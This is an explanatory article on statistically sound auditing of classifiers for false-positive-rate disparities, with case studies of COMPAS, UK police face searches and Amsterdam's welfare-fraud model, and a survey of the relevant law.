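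The number of negatives an auditor needs to detect a false-positive disparity depends on whether the subgroup's rate is higher or lower than the overall rate. Suppose the overall FPR is 10%. Showing that a subgroup's rate is lower takes about 35 negatives, even if none of them are flagged. Two negatives can be enough to show that it is higher if both are flagged, since the chance of that at the overall rate is only 1%. Such extreme disparities are rare, so the next table shows roughly how many negatives a subgroup needs for an 80% chance of detecting a more ordinary excess. The last column divides the 5% error rate equally among 1,000 tests, which is a simple way to limit the chance of wrongly reporting any disparity.

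| True FPR in the subgroup | One subgroup tested | 1,000 subgroups tested |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 64 |
| 20% | 85 | 240 |
| 15% | 320 | 920 |

Testing 1,000 subgroups instead of one roughly triples the number of negatives needed. Halving the excess false-positive rate to be detected multiplies that number by about four. An auditor can therefore test many intersections for large disparities, but will not have enough data to detect modest ones in small subgroups.

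Ferrara and colleagues also compared their test with fixed limits on 20 random splits each of the COMPAS and Adult data. A limit of 10 percentage points flagged some small groups whose intervals included zero and missed a large group with a small but significant disparity. No single limit on the size-weighted violation could separate the significant disparities from the others, because size-weighting loosens the limit for small subgroups faster than sampling error grows. These experiments compared rates of positive decisions, but the method extends to FPRs.

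### Training only on disparities that chance cannot explain

Most fairness training penalises a disparity even in a group of five people, without testing whether it could be due to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a method called SAFER that accounts for this uncertainty. SAFER starts from the significant excess, the distance between zero and the nearer end of a disparity's 95% confidence interval. A disparity of 15 points with an interval from 3 to 27 has a significant excess of 3 points. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero.

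During training, SAFER adds a penalty for the part of each disparity that exceeds about two standard errors. It holds this threshold constant within each update, so the model can't reduce the penalty by making the disparity estimate less certain. A second, much smaller penalty applies to all disparities because, without it, training tends to stall as disparities approach the threshold.

The experiments used neural networks trained on five datasets and measured disparities in true-positive rates. The table shows the lowest log loss (a measure of prediction error that penalises confident mistakes most) among the settings that at least halved the average significant excess.

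| Dataset | SAFER | Penalty on all disparities | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 | Did not reach the target |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 | Did not reach the target |
| German Credit | 0.535 | 0.536 | Did not reach the target |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.626 |
| Public health coverage | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

SAFER did best on all five datasets, but its lead was clear only on Adult, where the average subgroup had about five positives in the training data. The test also favours SAFER because it uses the measure that SAFER's penalty approximates. The comparison with exponentiated gradient, Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, is even weaker evidence because the older methods did not all use the same neural network.

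German Credit gives the clearest evidence that training can respond to sampling error. A model trained on it with no fairness penalty had almost no statistically significant disparities. Under a heavy penalty, SAFER's log loss stayed at about 0.53, but the log loss of a version without the significance threshold rose to 0.69, the same as giving everyone a 50% chance. That version lost all its predictive value while reducing disparities that may not have existed.

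Audits are more likely to miss real disparities in small subgroups. In a test with a planted gap of 15 percentage points, the audit found a significant disparity in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 positives, and 95% when it had 120. When the evidence for a subgroup is insufficient, SAFER largely withholds the correction. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such subgroups as unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as which attributes the classifier uses and how the organisation makes its decisions. SAFER could also penalise gaps in false-positive rates, but the experiments did not test this.

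### When the sample stands in for the population

The research on learners and auditors mostly leaves out sampling error. Kearns and colleagues treated their data as the whole population, so their results don't distinguish real disparities from those due to chance.

A rough calculation shows how much disparity chance could produce in the crime data. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of the roughly 1,400 lower-crime communities, and its mistakes are unrelated to the 18 protected attributes. If the attributes follow bell curves, a search over linear rules will typically find a violation of about 0.4 × 0.3 × √(18/1,400) × 0.7, or 0.01. (Here 0.4 is the height of the bell curve at its centre, 0.3 is the standard deviation of the mistakes and 0.7 is the lower-crime communities' share of the data.) The trained classifiers in the follow-up study had measured violations below 0.005. Training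 may therefore have removed chance patterns along with real disparities, and given up some accuracy for an equality that exists only in those records.

The auditor's best response in the game puts the full weight C on the subgroup with the largest violation in the sample, which favours subgroups whose violations are inflated by chance. Weighting violations by subgroup size limits this bias for small subgroups but doesn't remove it.

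An auditor can combine the two approaches by splitting the data. For infinite classes, Cherian and Candès suggest using one part to find a short list of subgroups and the other to test them. The search could use any method, including regression or an exact solver. If it returns one subgroup, the auditor needs to run only one ordinary test on the second part, with no correction for the millions of subgroups the search covered.

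Testing only the subgroup that the search names can prove that a violation exists, but it can't rule out violations elsewhere. If that subgroup passes, the search may have picked it because of noise and missed one with a real disparity. Ruling out violations requires bounds for every subgroup in G, which takes far more data.

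## What audits of deployed systems found

Auditors of deployed systems can rarely see every true label and protected attribute, as researchers using benchmark data can, and they depend on courts, police forces or the operator for their data. Three well-documented audits nevertheless measured false-positive rates by group, for a criminal risk score, a police face-search system and a welfare-fraud model. Each compared a fixed list of groups, and none searched a large class of subgroups for the worst violation.

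### COMPAS

Courts in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores from the company Northpointe when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request, kept those scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted a medium or high score (5 to 10 out of 10) as a positive label and used a new arrest within two years as the true label. It calculated error rates for 7,214 people.

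| Group | Not rearrested | Flagged among them | FPR | Size-weighted violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,795 | 805 | 44.8% | 0.031 |
| White defendants | 1,488 | 349 | 23.5% | 0.018 |
| Everyone | 3,963 | 1,282 | 32.3% | |

The last column is calculated from ProPublica's counts. Black defendants had 224 more false positives than they would have had at the overall rate, and white defendants had 132 fewer, so either group would be a certificate at a tolerance of 0.01. Each group's FPR has a standard error of about one percentage point, so chance cannot explain the 21-point gap. When ProPublica counted only high scores (8 to 10) as positive, the rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

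Northpointe replied that the score was informative and unbiased because, in ProPublica's summary, it correctly sorted Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate. The flag was right for 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants it was applied to. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to a defendant whom it wrongly classifies as a future criminal. Both sides' figures were correct, but they used different measures, which are hard to equalise at the same time when groups have different rearrest rates.

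*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they were not rearrested, but kept them if they were. According to the paper, this raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted the predictive values, but had little effect on the FPRs. The roughly 1,000 extra people had all been rearrested, and an FPR includes only people who were not. The mistake affects the size-weighted violation more, because that measure divides by the whole population. Without the extra people, it would be about 0.036 for Black defendants.

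ProPublica reported false-positive rates by race but not by race and sex together, although its own results gave reason to do so. Among defendants with a high score, 47.5% of women reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. Years later, Cherian and Candès used ProPublica's published data to test intersections and found that the disparity affecting Black defendants was mainly among the young.

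### Face searches in the UK

British police use face-recognition software to identify people in images from sources such as CCTV and doorbell cameras. An officer submits a photograph, called a probe, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the candidates that score above a threshold.

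The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software, which Cognitec makes. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for film extras, with some from the police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes. The volunteer was present in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914. The searches for absent volunteers are the negatives, and any of them that returned a candidate is a false positive.

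| Group | FPR at a threshold of 0.8 | Correct match found at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 91.9% |

A marginal audit would have found a disparity here but missed that it was concentrated among Black women. The FPR was 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women, but the rate for Black men was well below average. Black women were 15% of the volunteers and, if everyone contributed a similar number of searches, accounted for more than half of the false positives.

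An audit using the size-weighted constraint might have missed even this disparity. Over all the searches in the test, Black women's violation is about 0.006, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. Excluding the searches for people who were in the database raises it to about 0.011, just above the tolerance. The audit's result would therefore depend on how many searches of each kind the laboratory chose to run, even though Black women's FPR would be the same in both calculations.

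The false-positive rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. That standard error is about twice what nearly 600 independent searches would give, because the searches came from only 60 women and photographs of the same woman tend to produce the same mistakes. An auditor who counted photographs instead of people would underestimate the uncertainty.

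#### Who bears the false match

In these searches, a false match harms the person in the custody photograph, who could become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. In live face recognition, the person on camera is at risk, so *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* defines a false positive as wrongly identifying someone in the video.

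The National Physical Laboratory counted whose custody photographs came up as false matches. It weighted the probe images to resemble the people whom police arrest and set the match threshold at 0.7. Black women made up about 1% of those arrested but 9% of the wrong top candidates, while White men made up 69% of those arrested and 29% of the wrong top candidates. These proportions would be different in the real database, because the test database held equal numbers from each group.

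The test photographs were also mostly clear and well posed. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, ranked combinations of race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories by how accurately neural networks classified the sex of a face. Accuracy for the worst combination was up to 26 percentage points below overall accuracy. None of the remedies they tried, including training on more balanced samples, consistently removed the gaps. Their study used benchmark images and did not measure false matches, but it suggests that blurred photographs could affect some groups much more than others, which a list of groups based only on ethnicity, sex and age would miss.

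#### Raising the threshold, and lowering it again

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches in the test, so every group had the same FPR. But the share of correct matches that it missed rose from 1% to 8% overall, and from 1% to 17% among Black men. The differences in this share between ethnic groups were statistically significant, while the difference between Black men and Black women was not quite significant.

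Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches producing a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

This fall is hard to interpret because it combines correct and false matches. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed few correct matches. If the same was true of police photographs, most of the lost leads were false. But many correct matches may also have been lost if the police photographs were much poorer than the test ones. Police could have found out by following up a sample of the lost leads.

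The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software at the police's setting finds the true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. In the laboratory's test, it reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where Black women had an FPR of about 10% or more. The summary describes the disparity as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

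The police reissued their training and guidance on checking matches by eye. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that algorithm's test reports settings with high accuracy and no significant demographic variation. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that error rates are equal across groups. If a test found no false matches among 60 Black women, for example, up to about 5% of Black women could still be prone to them. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its own product had significantly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was available.

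The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in The Guardian, reports that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed corroboration. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results give no FPR for the whole process, which includes human checks that can stop a false match from leading to a false arrest.

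### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications an investigator should examine. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which stated gender or ethnic background, and flagged anyone whose risk score exceeded 0.56. An investigator could then ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

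The journalists behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* obtained the code and had the city run their tests on its data. They received results for eight yes-or-no characteristics:

- gender
- being under 30, under 40 or under 50
- Dutch citizenship and Western citizenship
- full-time and part-time parenthood.

They received no combinations, such as non-Western mothers. The next table shows the original model's results by citizenship.

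| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | 1.5 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% | 0.8 |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% | 1.3 |
| FPR | 43.9% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

The city chose to equalise the third measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but the disparity looks smaller on this measure than on the FPR. The measure equals the FPR multiplied by the share of applicants who are negatives, which in these data was about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch applicants. The model wrongly flagged a much larger share of the non-Dutch negatives than of the Dutch negatives.

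#### What the correction did

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training records. Among people whom caseworkers had labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. It did the reverse among everyone else. This weakened the link between nationality and the caseworkers' label in the data, and Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of false positives.

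The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this gap in FPR grew after the reweighting. The city had adjusted only for nationality, so the procedure did not penalise disparities across other attributes. An auditor in the game described earlier would have moved its multiplier to parents once their violation became the largest.

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on live applications. The bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, but the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed. In November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the pilot.

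Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low for the real population. Caseworkers had marked more than half of the training records as worth investigating, but the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have corrected the reversal. Before the model, the city's caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The pilot may have reproduced that pattern because its labels came from human judgement, but the published results cannot establish this.

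Constraining false-positive rates for every listed group, or even for every subgroup in a large class, would not have been enough in this case, because the constraint applies only to the population in the training data. A classifier that meets it in training can still violate it in use if the applicants or the caseworkers who label them change.

### When the true label is missing

The face-search test had reliable labels because the laboratory knew who each volunteer was. Courts and welfare offices learn the true label only through their own decisions, which also determine whose labels are missing.

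In fraud detection, an agency usually investigates only the people it flags. It then knows how many flags were wrong but not how many unflagged people were innocent, so it can't calculate the denominator of the FPR. In Amsterdam's data, treating every unflagged applicant as innocent would lower the estimated FPR from 44% to 27% for non-Dutch applicants and from 26% to 17% for Dutch ones, shrinking the gap from 18 points to 10. This assumption distorts the FPR less when true positives are rare, as in the Child Benefit case, because almost all unflagged people are innocent.

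An agency can fill this gap by checking a random sample of the people it did not flag. Amsterdam did something similar before its pilot, when experts reinvestigated flagged applications without consequences for the applicants.

Pretrial detention creates a different gap in the outcome data, because a defendant in jail has little chance to commit the predicted crime. Counting detained people as negatives would raise the FPR, since many of them had high scores. Excluding them limits the audit to people whom judges thought safe enough to release. Neither choice gives the FPR an auditor wants, and if judges detain one group more readily, the error differs between groups.

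Recorded labels can also be wrong. ProPublica could observe arrests but not crimes. Suppose 10% of the Black defendants recorded as reoffenders had done nothing that would have led to a white defendant's arrest. If they were flagged at the same rate as the other recorded reoffenders, reclassifying them as negatives would raise the FPR for Black defendants from 45% to about 47%. Wu and colleagues describe how predictive policing can make such errors grow. It sends officers to places with recorded crime, where they find more crime, and this feedback appears even when the initial crime records are random.

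### When the protected attribute is missing

An auditor cannot compute a group's FPR without knowing who belongs to it, and the available records often contain only a rough substitute. ProPublica used the race recorded by the sheriff's office. Amsterdam had data on nationality, which puts a Dutch citizen with Moroccan parents in the same group as one with Dutch parents. The face-search test used the volunteers' own descriptions of their ethnicity, but only 24 people were in the category "mixed and other", too few for a separate result.

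Random mistakes in records of protected attributes make disparities look smaller. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of negatives and actual false-positive rates of 40% and 20%. If the records put 10% of each group in the other, the measured rates are 38% and 22%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 16. Mistakes are more common in intersectional subgroups, because one wrong attribute is enough to put someone in the wrong subgroup. Non-random mistakes can widen or narrow the measured gap. For example, if officers are more likely to record a person as Black when they consider that person suspicious, the group recorded as Black will contain more of the people a risk score tends to flag.

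### Trusting the answers

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records with Lighthouse Reports, so city staff ran the tests and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied false numbers, although it saw no sign of this and its results largely matched the city's internal reports. A more concrete problem was that the city could not reproduce some of its own earlier analysis, including the division between training and test data.

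Auditors also depend on operators to disclose that a problem exists. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias in police face searches only about a week before the report was published, despite regular contact with the Home Office. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO asked all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the choice of people on a watchlist.

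Several auditors could reduce their dependence on the operator by pooling their own evidence. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies this for language models used as classifiers. Each auditor, perhaps a hospital or a charity, sends the model its own private cases and shares only four counts: the number of cases from each of two groups, and how many of each the model labelled positive. Adding up the counts gives the same answer as one audit of all the cases, whereas averaging the auditors' separate results does not, because each auditor may see an unusual part of the population.

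One test examined a content filter, a language model that labels online comments toxic or acceptable. It labelled comments about Muslims toxic 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. Some of the comments may have been toxic, so this gap in flag rates does not show how often the filter wrongly flagged acceptable ones.

Pooling creates a new weakness because nobody can check another auditor's counts. In the simplest version of the content-filter audit, two dishonest auditors among 22 could make the filter appear fair by inventing acceptable comments about Muslims. Adding a third reversed the direction of the measured disparity.

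Biswas and colleagues' defence is to audit in rounds, with a fixed number of cases per round, and to compare each auditor's counts with that auditor's earlier ones. Honest auditors keep drawing from the same set of cases, so their counts stay fairly consistent. An auditor trying to cancel out everyone else's results has to keep adjusting their counts, and the others then give those counts less weight. Comparing auditors with one another would work less well, since an honest auditor with unusual cases would look suspicious.

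The defence reduced the error in the estimated disparity by up to 78% on average. Clearly unfair models never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit remained hard to judge, because a small shift can change the verdict. The method assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate with one another, and that the company answers auditors' queries as it answers everyone else's.

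It can also measure FPRs if the auditors know the true label of every case. Relying on those labels would give a dishonest auditor something else to falsify, and it brings back the problem of missing labels. A search over subgroups would also need separate counts for each one, and the counts for small intersections could reveal information about individuals.

### What the law requires

None of the main legal regimes for these systems requires equal false-positive rates. New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring a subgroup audit. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission a bias audit before using an automated tool to screen candidates. The audit compares selection rates, or rates of above-median scores, across a fixed list of groups defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Black women.

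Groups with equal selection rates can still have different error rates. For example, a tool might select 20 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, all of them qualified. If the first group has 50 qualified applicants and the second has 20, the tool rejects 30 qualified people in the first group and none in the second. With rejection as the positive label, the FPRs are 60% and 0%, but the audit shows no disparity because the selection rates are equal. The law requires employers to publish a summary of the results but sets no pass mark.

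US federal policy moved away from disparate impact in 2025. Under that doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. An executive order in April directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step repealed the statute that covers employment discrimination, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

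Public bodies in Britain must have due regard to equality, a duty the Home Office cited when it published the face-search results. The duty concerns how public bodies reach decisions and does not set a maximum error rate for any group.

The European Union's AI Act classifies many welfare and police systems as "high-risk". It requires their developers to examine data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to report accuracy for particular groups where appropriate. It also permits limited use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, which could help auditors who lack data on protected attributes. It does not specify which fairness measure or subgroups to use, or how large a disparity is acceptable. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at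 the latest for uses such as welfare and policing.
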